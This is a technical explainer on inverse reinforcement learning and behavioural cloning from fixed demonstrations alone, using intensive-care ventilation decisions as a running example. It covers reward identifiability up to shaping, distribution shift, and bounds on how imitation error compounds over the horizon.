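# Offline inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations alone, without a simulator or known dynamics

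## What the learner has and lacks in the strictly batch setting

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what reward a decision-maker was pursuing from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. As Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, economists have worked on the same model for decades under the name "dynamic discrete choice", for example to infer what workers value from the jobs they take. Most algorithms for the inverse problem test their guesses by running a trial version of the behaviour, in the world or in a simulation, and observing where it ends up. In the strictly batch setting, the learner cannot do this. It has a fixed set of recorded demonstrations, and it cannot act, simulate, or question the demonstrator.

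Intensive care is a good example. *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* (Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar, 2020) uses MIMIC-III, a database of real intensive-care patients' physiological measurements and treatments at one-day intervals. In the simplest version of the task, the only decision is whether to put the patient on a ventilator that day.

The *state*, s, is the day's measurements, and the *action*, a, is ventilating or not ventilating. A *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each state, so "ventilate nine times in ten when blood oxygen is this low" is part of a policy. A *demonstration* is one patient's recorded sequence of states and actions. The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the current state and action. In this example, they depend on the patient's physiology and whatever else the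 hospital does overnight. The *reward*, r(s,a), is a number for how good it is, in the clinicians' judgment, to take action a in state s. It is not recorded on the chart. The *discount*, β, is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t days away counts β^t times as much as the same reward today.

Authors differ slightly on what each record in the data contains. Kang uses state, action and next-state triples. Jarrett and colleagues assume only state-action pairs, but mention that some algorithms also need the next state. The difference matters because the recorded next states are the only information about the dynamics that a strictly batch learner gets.

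One more quantity comes up constantly. The *occupancy* of a policy is how often it visits each state and action, with later steps discounted:

d(s,a) = (1 − β) Σ_t β^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Here P(s_t = s, a_t = a) is the probability that the patient is in state s and receives action a on day t, and the factor (1 − β) makes the occupancy sum to one. With β = 0.9, the first day has a weight of 0.1, the second 0.09, and the day ten days after the first about 0.035. Occupancy depends on both the policy and the dynamics. Two hospitals could follow the same ventilation protocol exactly and still have different occupancies if their patients respond differently. Even when a policy is fully specified, finding its occupancy therefore requires either running it or knowing the dynamics.

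### Soft-optimal choice

Clinicians do not treat identical charts identically. A model in which they always take the single best action would give such records a probability of zero, and much of the literature therefore assumes *soft-optimal choice*, in which better actions are merely more likely:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_a′ exp Q(s,a′)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

Q(s,a), the action value, is the long-run worth of taking action a in state s and choosing softly from then on. V(s), the state value, is the long-run worth of being in state s before choosing an action. The next state is s′, E is the average over next states under the transition dynamics for s and a, and the sums run over the available actions. The second and third lines together are the *soft Bellman equation*. If, for some patient, Q is 2 for ventilating and 1 for not ventilating, the rule gives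 ventilation a probability of about 0.73, and V is about 2.31. V always lies between the highest available Q and that Q plus the logarithm of the number of actions, so the third line works as a smoothed maximum.

These equations can be derived from two models. In the economists' model, each action brings a private random shock on top of the reward, and the agent takes the action with the largest total. The machine-learning model has no shocks; instead, the agent earns a bonus for entropy, or keeping its choices random. At a given state, this agent picks probabilities q_a to maximise Σ q_a Q(s,a) − Σ q_a log q_a. Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, makes q_a proportional to exp Q(s,a), and substituting this into the objective gives the log-sum formula for V. Kang proves that Gumbel-distributed shocks with zero mean and unit scale lead to exactly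 the same equations as an entropy bonus of weight one, so the two models cannot be distinguished from any record of states, actions and next states.

For any given reward, discount and dynamics, exactly one Q satisfies the equation. Starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to it. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most β, so with β = 0.9, at most about half a percent of the original error remains after fifty passes. This requires computing E[V(s′)], the only term in the three lines that contains the dynamics. The choice rule doesn't contain that term, so a learner can estimate from records alone how often clinicians ventilate a given kind of patient, but inferring a reward from those frequencies requires the expectation.

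### The classical loop and where it breaks

The best-known algorithm comes from Abbeel and Ng (2004), and Lee and colleagues (2019) write it out step by step in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), where φ might list whether the patient is on a ventilator and whether blood oxygen is in the normal range, and w holds the unknown weights. A policy's *feature expectations* are the average discounted totals of each feature under that policy. Before its loop begins, the algorithm estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations directly from the records by averaging over patients.

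1. Propose a reward, which means a set of weights. The records are enough for this.
2. Find the policy that does best under that reward. **This needs the dynamics, a simulator or a live environment**, because which action is best depends on where each action leads.
3. Roll that policy out (run it, many times) and average its features. **This needs the dynamics, a simulator or a live environment** again.
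4. Compare the policy's feature expectations with the demonstrator's. This is arithmetic.
5. Revise the weights so that the demonstrator outscores the candidate policies found so far, and go back to step 2. The loop stops once the two sets of averages are close enough.

Suppose the clinicians' patients average four discounted days on the ventilator, and the candidate policy's patients average six. The revised reward will then make ventilator time less attractive, and the next candidate will use less of it. If two policies have the same feature expectations, they are guaranteed to earn the same expected return under every reward of this weighted-sum form, including the true reward if it has that form. The final weights may still not be the true ones, because some changes to a reward (shaping) don't change the best behaviour.

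Later algorithms compare the demonstrator with the learner differently, but they still need rollouts. Maximum-entropy methods look for a reward under which the demonstrator's return is close to that of the best soft-optimal policy, and they have to find that policy for every reward they try. Adversarial methods train a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's states and actions from the learner's and use its output as a reward, so they need examples of the learner's behaviour. Jarboui and Perchet (2021) point out in *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, throughout this family of methods, both solving for the policy and updating the reward assume that the algorithm can sample trajectories from the policy.

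Suppose the ventilator records show that clinicians ventilated a patient on a day when the candidate policy would not have. The chart records the patient's condition the next morning, but not what it would have been without ventilation. Every later day of the candidate policy's rollout depends on that missing information.

### Five settings

A learner can have more or less access to the dynamics. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) distinguishes a forward model from a generative model. A forward model lets the learner start where episodes normally start and follow a policy, much like running trials on a ward. A generative model returns a sampled next state for any state and action the learner chooses, as a good simulator would. Adding the other common arrangements gives five settings.

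| Setting | What the learner has besides demonstrations | How it can carry out steps 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics | The probability of every next state, for every state and action | Calculation, or any number of exact simulated runs |
| Simulator | Sampled next states, often from any starting point it picks | Simulated runs, as faithful as the simulator |
| Live interaction | Real runs from the usual starting states | Trial and error, at real cost |
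| Demonstrations with supplementary data | Recorded transitions from other, often non-expert, behaviour | Estimation, as far as the extra records reach |
| Demonstrations only (strictly batch) | Nothing | Estimation from the demonstrator's own transitions |

The word "offline" covers both of the last two rows, and several papers with "offline inverse reinforcement learning" in the title belong to the fourth row. Jarboui and Perchet combine a few expert demonstrations with a separate exploratory dataset. *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines offline inverse reinforcement learning as using both an expert dataset and a lower-quality "diverse" one. The abstract of *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) refers to a finite set of expert demonstrations, but the method first estimates the dynamics from a dataset of transitions that, in the experiments,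 comes from other sources. *TROFI* (2025) doesn't need optimal demonstrations, but it learns from ranked trajectories, and a strictly batch learner has no rankings.

The extra data can account for much of a method's performance. Zeng and colleagues gave their algorithm 5,000 expert demonstrations in each test and varied only the supplementary set. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the policy earned an average return of 7,641 with a middling supplementary set and 11,231 with the set that best covered the expert's states and actions. The expert earned 12,175, and behavioural cloning (supervised learning of the expert's action from the state, with the demonstrations alone) earned 4,472. On another robot, Walker2d, the same change of dataset raised the return by only about five percent. The size of the effect varies a lot, but a fourth-row result is still weak evidence of how the same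 method would perform in the fifth.

Text generation is mostly not a strictly batch problem, because its dynamics are deterministic and the learner knows them. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe it in the same terms as above. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is the old text with the token appended. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is". A learner with a collection of well-written answers therefore lacks only the reward and belongs in the first row of the table, since it can roll out any policy it has the computing time for. However, the episode in this formulation ends when the answer does. In a negotiation or a tutoring session, the next state also includes the other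 person's reply, which the learner can't work out by appending its own tokens. For those replies, a learner with only old transcripts is in the fifth row.

### Distribution shift, coverage and off-policy evaluation

A learner fits its policy or reward to the states that the demonstrator reached, but its own policy then reaches others. If the policy takes patients off the ventilator a day earlier than the clinicians did, the next day it faces patients unlike any in the records, and a poor choice there leads to a still less familiar state. This is *distribution shift*, or covariate shift. Yue and colleagues stress that it affects the reward as well as the policy. A learned reward can account for the recorded states but assign misleading values elsewhere, and a policy that maximises it will steer towards states where the reward is misleadingly high. Jarboui and Perchet describe how live interaction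 corrects such errors. A learner that overrates an action tries it, observes the disappointing outcome, and corrects the estimate at the next update. With fixed records, the error remains and feeds into the estimates for neighbouring states.

*Coverage* refers to which states and actions appear in the data. Competent demonstrators cover the space badly because they avoid the bad actions that a learner would need to see to know how bad they are. Under soft-optimal choice with two actions, a demonstrator picks an action whose Q is 7 lower than the other's about once in 1,100 visits to that state. Lazzati and colleagues quantify the effect of coverage for small, finite problems. In their offline guarantee, the required number of samples is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero probability with which the batch data visit a state and action, so if the rarest pair goes from one visit in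 a hundred to one in a thousand, the bound rises tenfold. Zeng and colleagues show that their objective tolerates gaps in the transition data as long as the data cover the states and actions that the expert visits. However, their bound applies only to how well the learned reward predicts the expert's own choices, not to what happens after an action that nobody took.

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how one policy would perform from data that a different policy produced. It is the obvious substitute for step 3 of the loop, and later it returns as a way of scoring the finished policy. One approach reweights the recorded patients by how likely the candidate policy was to treat them as the clinicians did. The weights multiply from day to day. If the candidate ventilates with probability 0.9 where the clinicians did so with probability 0.1, a patient whom they ventilated five days running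 counts 9^5 = 59,049 times over, and one chart can swamp the rest. Klein, Geist and Pietquin (2011), in *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning*, took another route, which rests on the fact that feature expectations obey a Bellman equation of their own:

μ(s,a) = φ(s,a) + β E[μ(s′,a′)]

Here μ(s,a) is the discounted total of the features from state s and action a onwards, and a′ is the action that the candidate policy would take in the next state. Each feature is treated as a reward, and recorded transitions are enough to fit μ without a rollout. Klein and colleagues fitted it with a linear method, which Lee and colleagues replaced with a neural network. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, both versions still have the coverage problem, and the estimate can be badly biased where the candidate policy departs from the recorded transitions. They work around this by starting the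 loop from a policy already trained by supervised learning to be close to the demonstrator's, so that later candidates do not move far from it. This presumably helps, but it also limits the search to policies near the demonstrator's. Jarrett and colleagues object more generally that adaptations of this kind repeat an error-prone estimate every time the reward is revised.

### How the setting got its name

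Klein and colleagues introduced the batch version in 2011, calling the problem apprenticeship learning, the older name for learning to act from an expert's demonstrations. They noted that earlier algorithms needed at least a generative model to evaluate the intermediate policies. By 2019 "batch" was being used loosely, so Lee and colleagues called their setting "truly batch" to specify that the learner receives only expert demonstrations. Of the two related settings they distinguished it from, one also needs non-expert data from another policy, and the other makes further queries to the expert.

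Jarrett and colleagues coined "strictly batch" in 2020 for learning from demonstrated behaviour with no reward signal, no knowledge of the dynamics and no further interaction. Their goal was a policy, so the term first referred to imitation rather than reward recovery. It stayed in use even though Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) criticised the original method in *A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning*. They argued that the state distribution the method fits may be unrelated to the states its policy would visit, since computing those takes samples from the environment. Smith, Maystre and colleagues (2023) write of a "strict data paradigm" in *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning*, and *Markov Balance Satisfaction Improves Performance in Strictly Batch Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) explicitly excludes supplementary data. In their overview of problem settings,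 Sun and van der Schaar file the method of Jarrett and colleagues under "Offline-IRL", but Yue and colleagues use that label for a problem with two datasets, so a reader has to check what data each method takes before comparing results.

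## What recorded choices reveal about a reward

Suppose the hospital's records went on forever. For any state that keeps recurring, the share of visits on which the clinicians ventilated would converge to the probability that they ventilate in that state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that counting next states also recovers the transition dynamics for every state-action pair that keeps recurring. A learner with such records would know the policy and the dynamics exactly but still could not work out the reward. A better estimation method wouldn't help, because the reward can't be determined even with unlimited data.

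### From choice frequencies to action values

V(s) is the logarithm of the sum in the denominator of the choice rule, so the rule is equivalent to log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). V(s) is the same for every action in a state. Subtracting the equation for action b from the equation for action a therefore removes it:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

A strictly batch learner can apply this directly to the records. In the earlier ventilation example, the learner recovers a difference of 1 between the action values from the 73% ventilation rate.

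Economists call this step Hotz–Miller inversion, after Hotz and Miller (1993). Their version also covers other distributions of the private shocks, replacing the logarithm with a different function of the choice probabilities. The figure of 1 therefore depends on the assumed choice rule as well as on the records. Human choices may not follow any such rule. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard rules before the inferred reward goes wrong. The units are also a convention, because the scale of the reward can't be separated from the randomness of the choices, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) note in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Doubling both the rewards and the weight on the entropy bonus gives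 the same choice frequencies, so researchers normally set that weight to one.

The identity only compares actions within a state. Suppose ventilation is better than no ventilation by 1 for both a patient with pneumonia and a patient with heart failure. These differences don't determine which condition the clinicians would rather see in a patient tomorrow, but that comparison is needed to separate today's reward from the value of what comes next using the soft Bellman equation.

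### The shaping result and its converse

Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)]

This leaves soft-optimal behaviour unchanged. The proof, which Kang gives in full, starts with a guess at the new action values, Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s). Adding Φ(s) to every action value in a state multiplies each term of the sum inside V by exp Φ(s), so the new state value is Ṽ(s) = V(s) + Φ(s). Substituting this into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for r̃ gives

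r̃(s,a) + β E[Ṽ(s′)] = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)] + β E[V(s′)] + β E[Φ(s′)] = Q(s,a) + Φ(s)

The two Φ(s′) terms cancel, and the result is Q̃ again. Only one function satisfies the equation for a given reward, so Q̃ is the action value under r̃. The values of all actions in a state change by the same amount, so the differences between them, and hence the choice probabilities, stay the same.

A shaped reward can look very different from the original yet lead to the same treatment decisions. Let Φ be 10 when a patient's blood oxygen is normal and 0 when it is low, with β = 0.9. An action that is certain to take the patient from low to normal now loses 9 points, and one that is certain to take the patient from normal to low gains 10, so the shaped reward appears to penalize recovery. However, each later day on which oxygen stays normal earns an extra point, and these points have a discounted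 total of 9, which offsets the loss.

The converse is that shaping is the *only* freedom left. Substituting Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[V(s′)] into log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β E[V(s′)]

Every reward that produces π must satisfy this equation with its own V. If two rewards r₁ and r₂ both produce π, subtracting one equation from the other cancels log π and leaves a shaping term with Φ = V₁ − V₂. Cao and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that, for *any* function v on the states, exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal with v as the state value. The records determine π without constraining v.

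Economists had reached this point earlier. Rust showed in 1994 that dynamic discrete choice models are not identified in general, and Magnac and Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) determined exactly what must be assumed to identify them. In their two-period model, once an analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future utility of one reference action, exactly one set of utilities for the other actions fits the observed choices. Fixing these three items differently gives another model that fits equally well. The converse above takes the discount factor and shock distribution as known, so its family of rewards is, if anything, too small. An analyst cannot recover the discount factor from choices alone. Magnac and Thesmar cite Manski's result that any forward-looking model has a static equivalent, in which the agent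 ignores the future.

With 50 patient states and two actions, a reward consists of 100 numbers. The two choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only 50 independent numbers and leaves 50 of the reward's numbers undetermined, one per state. The ambiguity is larger when the demonstrator always takes the single best action. A constant reward is then consistent with the choices, because it makes every policy optimal. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, mention another reward that always works, which is 0 for the expert's action and −1 for every other action.

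The soft-optimal counterpart of that trick is to set v to zero everywhere, which makes the reward log π(a|s). Van der Laan and colleagues use this reward as a convenient representative of the family. However, it is useless for predicting how behaviour would change under new dynamics. Its state value is zero whatever the dynamics are, so it always predicts the same choices. If a new technique made ventilation much safer, this reward would predict that clinicians ventilate as often as before, while the true reward would presumably predict an increase. The two rewards agree under the old dynamics but can disagree under new ones, because the shaping term contains an average over next states, which changes with the dynamics. Cao and colleagues give this as the reason for wanting the specific reward, since any member of the family is good enough for imitating the demonstrator in the original environment.

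### A worked example

In state s, clinicians choose action a 80% of the time and action b 20% of the time. By the log-ratio identity, the action values differ by ln 4 = 1.39. Action a always leads to state x and action b always leads to state y, and β = 0.9. Writing out the two action values gives

r(s,a) − r(s,b) = 1.39 − 0.9 [V(x) − V(y)]

If x and y are equally good states to be in, a's immediate reward is 1.39 higher than b's. If V(x) exceeds V(y) by 2, a's immediate reward is 0.41 lower than b's (1.39 − 1.80 = −0.41). The difference in reward changes sign where V(x) − V(y) is about 1.54. So the clinicians may prefer a in itself, or they may dislike it (it could be invasive and risk infection) and choose it for the sake of the patient's condition tomorrow. Both explanations produce the same 80/20 split. The clinicians' choices in x and y don't settle which is right, because they only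 compare actions within each state.

Magnac and Thesmar make the same point more generally, showing that differences in utility between actions are identified in a static model but not in a dynamic one. They also show that once the discount factor and shock distribution are fixed, the difference in value between certain *plans* can still be recovered. By the choice rule, the value of taking b in state x is V(x) + log π(b|x). A plan of "a today, b tomorrow, then choose freely" is therefore worth Q(s,a) + β log π(b|x), and "b today, b tomorrow, then choose freely" is worth Q(s,b) + β log π(b|y). If clinicians choose b half the time in x and a tenth of the time in y, the first plan is better by 1.39 + 0.9 (ln 0.5 − ln 0.1) = 2.83, a calculation that requires no assumption about V.

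Van der Laan and colleagues extend this to whole policies. Over a complete sequence of states, the shaping terms cancel from one day to the next, leaving only Φ of the starting state. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the value of every policy that starts from the same patients under the same dynamics, so the *difference* in value between two policies is the same for every reward in the family. To judge whether a proposed protocol is better than current practice by the clinicians' own standards, a learner can score both with log π and subtract. But it still needs the dynamics to predict where each policy would lead.

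### Three gaps, and what a simulator would do about them

A strictly batch learner has three separate gaps in what it can find out, and a perfect simulator would fully close only one of them.

| Gap | Would more records of the same kind close it? | Would an accurate simulator close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping: many rewards fit the same policy, even with known dynamics | No | No |
| Unknown dynamics: E[V(s′)] has to be estimated | Yes, for states and actions that keep recurring | Yes |
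| Coverage: some states and actions are absent from the data | Only for those the demonstrator would eventually reach or try | It would supply the consequences, but not the demonstrator's choices |

The proof above already assumed known dynamics, so a simulator would not remove the ambiguity. More information has to come from the demonstrator. Cao and colleagues prove that observing choices made with the same reward under two different discount factors, or two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, determines that reward up to a constant. In the example, suppose that at a second hospital both a and b lead to x. Their future values then cancel, and the choice frequencies reveal the difference between their immediate rewards. If clinicians there have the same reward and choose a 40% of the time, a's immediate reward is lower by ln 1.5 = 0.41, so V(x) exceeds V(y) by about 2 at the first hospital.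 A simulator could reproduce the second hospital's patients, but it couldn't show what its clinicians would choose.

The two settings need to be sufficiently different. Cao and colleagues warn that when the settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies and dynamics can turn into large errors in the reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the dynamics under which the expert demonstrates next. In their experiments, the learner needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward. A strictly batch learner can't request demonstrations, so its dataset would already have to contain variation in the dynamics, for example by pooling data from hospitals whose clinicians have the same goals.

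Deadlines are another possible source of variation. In the last period of an episode, only the terminal reward is still to come, so if it is known, the choice frequencies reveal differences in immediate reward. Cao and colleagues show that a known terminal reward, together with enough variety in where the actions lead, can determine the reward up to a constant, but Magnac and Thesmar conclude that a terminal date does not help identify the reward. The results are compatible because Magnac and Thesmar treat time as part of the state, which allows the reward to differ in every period, whereas the result of Cao and colleagues depends on assuming that the demonstrator's reward stays the same throughout. Other assumptions, such as fixing the reward of one anchor action in every state, can also remove the ambiguity. Without any such assumption, a learner can report a set of rewards instead of a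 single one.

**Unknown dynamics.** Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, observed that behaviour depends on the dynamics as well as the reward, so a mistake about the dynamics leads to a mistake about the reward. In the version of the example where V(x) exceeds V(y) by 2, action a's immediate reward is lower by 0.41. If a learner with few records wrongly estimates that a leads to x only 70% of the time and to y otherwise, it will calculate a's future advantage as 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26 instead of 1.80, and conclude that a's immediate reward is *higher* by 0.13. Herman and colleagues objected that existing methods assumed either extra samples of the dynamics or demonstrations rich enough to reveal them, and that often neither is available. They fitted the reward and the dynamics jointly, which made both estimates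 more accurate on a synthetic problem and a transfer task. An accurate simulator would remove the problem.

Under soft-optimal choice, every action has some chance of being chosen, so unlimited records would include every action in every state that recurs. Finite records can miss some actions. If one of two actions is absent from a thousand visits to a state, the learner can conclude with 95% confidence that its value is at least about 5.8 below the other's, but the records give no upper limit on the gap.

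Lazzati and colleagues (2024) show that when a demonstrator never varies, even infinite samples leave the dynamics unknown for every state and action outside the data, which makes it impossible to learn the full set of rewards compatible with an optimal expert. This holds even though their definition of that set requires the expert's behaviour to be optimal only in the states the expert reaches. Checking whether the expert's action was best means comparing it with actions that nobody took. A simulator would solve this part of the problem by showing where those actions lead.

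A simulator would not help infer the reward in states that the demonstrator never enters. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for fixed dynamics and starting states, the reward is identifiable only up to shaping and arbitrary changes in states that the optimal policy never visits. If no patient in the records has a particular rare lung condition, for example, a simulator might accurately predict how such a patient would respond to ventilation, but the records contain no decisions about whether to ventilate one, so there are no choice frequencies from which to infer a reward.

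## The view that the policy should be learned directly, without a reward

Unlimited records would determine the clinicians' policy exactly but leave their reward ambiguous. So if the goal is to treat patients as these clinicians do, in the same hospital, a learner that infers the reward first is solving a harder problem than it needs to. Behavioural cloning goes straight to the policy. It treats each recorded state as an input and the recorded action as its label, and picks the policy that minimises the *log loss*

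−(1/M) Σ_k log π(a_k|s_k)

where the sum runs over the M recorded decisions. If clinicians ventilated 73 of 100 patients with the same chart, the loss is lowest when the policy gives ventilation a probability of 0.73 in that state. Real charts are rarely identical, so the policy is usually a neural network, which tends to give similar patients similar probabilities.

The formula contains no next state, discount or dynamics, and it doesn't assume soft-optimal choice, so it works just as well for clinicians who ventilate out of habit or because of a hospital rule as for those who weigh the consequences. Agrawal, Dahlin and colleagues (2024), in *Markov Balance Satisfaction Improves Performance in Strictly Batch Offline Imitation Learning*, give this as a reason to avoid rewards, since a human demonstrator may not be maximising one. An analyst can also check a cloned policy against decisions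 held out from training, but can't check an inferred reward this way because the records contain no rewards. However, a cloned policy, like the reward log π, can't predict how the clinicians' choices would change under new dynamics.

The main objection to cloning concerns what happens when the policy makes a whole series of decisions.

### How errors compound

A treatment policy's mistakes can affect its later performance because its actions affect the states it faces next, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph does no better or worse on the next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the *horizon*, H, the number of decisions in an episode.

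Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) restate the theorem with its assumptions in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. Each step has a reward between 0 and 1, with no discounting, and the expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. If the learner picks a different action with probability ε, averaged over the states the *expert* visits, its expected total reward is below the expert's by at most the smaller of εH² and H.

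The square comes from assuming that the learner never recovers from a mistake. It makes its first mistake on day t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and in the worst case it loses the reward for that day and every later one, a total of H − t + 1. With ε = 0.01, the expected loss is 0.53 over a ten-day stay and 1.97 over a twenty-day stay, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples it. If the learner lost only that day's reward with each mistake, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

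Many mistakes do less harm than this. If a policy takes a patient off the ventilator too early, it can often put them back on the next day. The theorem also takes the error rate ε as given, without specifying how many demonstrations a learner would need to achieve it. Ross and Bagnell showed that the loss can be this large using an example with a hypothetical learner that errs at rate ε. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in this example, cloning reproduces the expert perfectly after a single demonstration.

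### What no learner can avoid without interaction

Rajaraman and colleagues therefore asked how much reward any method must lose, given N demonstrations and nothing else. They assume a finite number of states, S, and allow the expert to follow a different rule at each step, so the right treatment for a given chart may differ between day three and day four.

For a deterministic expert, cloning's expected shortfall is at most a constant times SH²/N. Cloning copies the expert perfectly in every state that appears in the data for that day, so it can err only in missing states. If the expert reaches a state on a given day with probability p, all N demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. That state therefore adds at most p(1 − p)^N to the error rate ε, which is never more than 1/(eN), where e is about 2.72. Summing over the states gives ε ≤ S/(eN), and multiplying by H², as in the theorem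 above, bounds the shortfall. With 50 patient states and 1,000 patients, ε is at most 1.8%, so the shortfall is at most 1.8 out of 10 for ten-day stays and 7.4 out of 20 for twenty-day stays.

They also prove a matching lower bound. For any learning method, there is some environment and some deterministic expert for which the expected shortfall is at least a constant times SH²/N, up to the maximum of H. If a state is missing from the records, they don't show what the expert would do there or where any action leads. The learner has to choose arbitrarily, and in a suitably constructed environment a wrong choice means no reward for the rest of the episode. The bound still holds if the learner can act in the environment for N episodes and ask the expert what to do in every state it reaches. In the worst case, no other use of the same records can improve on cloning by more than a constant factor,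 which is a strong argument for cloning.

Cloning is also close to optimal when the expert randomises. Rajaraman and colleagues analyse a learner that copies the recorded action frequencies in the states it has data for and chooses actions uniformly at random in the others. Its expected shortfall is at most a constant times SH² log(N)/N, regardless of the number of actions.

Knowing the dynamics helps, at least when the expert is deterministic. Rajaraman and colleagues' method, MIMIC-MD, copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half of the demonstrations. For the remaining states, it calculates where each candidate policy would go after leaving the familiar ones, and picks the candidate whose visits best match those in the second half. This reduces the bound to SH^(3/2)/N, a tenfold improvement when H is 100. So the states the expert visits contain useful information beyond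 the actions taken in them, but MIMIC-MD can use it only by calculating where its own candidates would go, which a strictly batch learner can't do.

### When log-loss cloning avoids the horizon penalty

The lower bound depends on the expert having a separate rule for every step. A longer stay then means more rules to learn, and what the learner finds out about day three doesn't help on day four. In practice, people usually train one network and use it at every step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this *parameter sharing* can remove the quadratic growth.

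They assume that the learner picks from a finite set of K candidate policies that includes the expert's own (an assumption called *realizability*), that the expert is deterministic, and that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall of log-loss cloning is then at most

8R log(2K/δ)/N

The horizon doesn't appear in this formula, but R or K can depend on it. If the only reward is 1 for surviving the stay, R is 1 however long the stay lasts. If each day has a reward of up to 1, R equals H and the bound grows linearly with H.

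With 50 states, two actions and one rule for all days, there are K = 2^50 candidate policies. For 1,000 patients and 95% confidence, the bound is 3.1 out of 10 for ten-day stays and 6.1 out of 20 for twenty-day stays, or 31% of the maximum in both cases, whereas the earlier bound rose from 18% to 37%. The two bounds are different kinds of guarantee, so only their growth is comparable. With a separate rule for each day, K becomes 2^(50H). Its logarithm then grows with H, so the bound again grows quadratically, in agreement with Rajaraman and colleagues.

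The proof counts the episodes that contain a mistake instead of counting each mistake. Let q be the share of the expert's episodes in which a candidate policy would disagree with the expert at least once. The candidate and the expert behave identically up to their first disagreement, so q is the same whether the expert or the candidate is in control. The candidate loses at most R in episodes with a disagreement and nothing in the others, so its shortfall is at most Rq.

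It remains to show that q is small. If all the candidates are deterministic, a single disagreement with the records makes a candidate's log loss infinite and rules it out. A candidate with a given q avoids any disagreement over N demonstrations with probability (1 − q)^N. With K candidates, any remaining candidate is therefore unlikely to have a q much above log(K)/N. The older argument bounded the error rate per day by roughly this amount, then multiplied by H to convert it to a rate per episode, which introduced the extra factor.

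Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on linear growth in general. Even with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, every method has a shortfall of at least a constant times H/N on some problem with a reward of up to 1 per step. This holds even if the learner knows the dynamics, can query the expert, and never loses more than 1 in long-run reward from a single wrong action. Interaction can still help when the policy has separate parameters for each step.

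The result is weaker for experts who randomise, and soft-optimal demonstrators always do. The shortfall is then at most of order

√(σ² log(K/δ)/N) + R log(N) log(K/δ)/N

Here σ² is the expected sum, over an episode, of the squared difference between the long-run value of the action taken and the average value of the expert's choices in that state. If two treatments always differ by 1 in long-run value and clinicians pick the better one 73% of the time, each day contributes 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.2, and a ten-day stay contributes 2. In the worst case, a 50/50 choice on the first day decides whether the episode earns the full R or nothing, and σ² is R²/4, or 25 for the same stay. The number of demonstrations needed for a given shortfall then grows with H², and Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this.

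Foster and colleagues' rate for random experts, 1/√N, is slower than Rajaraman and colleagues' log(N)/N because Rajaraman and colleagues bound the average shortfall over all the datasets a learner might receive. Copied frequencies are too high in some datasets and too low in others, and the effects on reward largely cancel in the average. Foster and colleagues show that the shortfall from a single dataset can be of order σ/√N with a probability of at least one in eight. Their result is more relevant to a hospital, which has only one dataset.

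| Source | Expert | Further assumptions | Shortfall in total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Deterministic | Reward of 0 to 1 per step; error rate ε in the expert's states | At most εH² |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, cloning | Deterministic | Reward of 0 to 1 per step; S states; separate rule per step | At most order SH²/N on average |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, any method | Deterministic, worst case | As above, without known dynamics | At least order SH²/N on average |
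| Rajaraman and colleagues, MIMIC-MD | Deterministic | As above, with known dynamics | At most order SH^(3/2)/N on average |
| Foster and colleagues, log-loss cloning | Deterministic | Expert among K candidates; total reward of 0 to R | At most 8R log(2K/δ)/N, with probability 1 − δ |
| Foster and colleagues, log-loss cloning | Random | As above | At most order √(σ² log(K/δ)/N) + R log(N) log(K/δ)/N, with probability 1 − δ |

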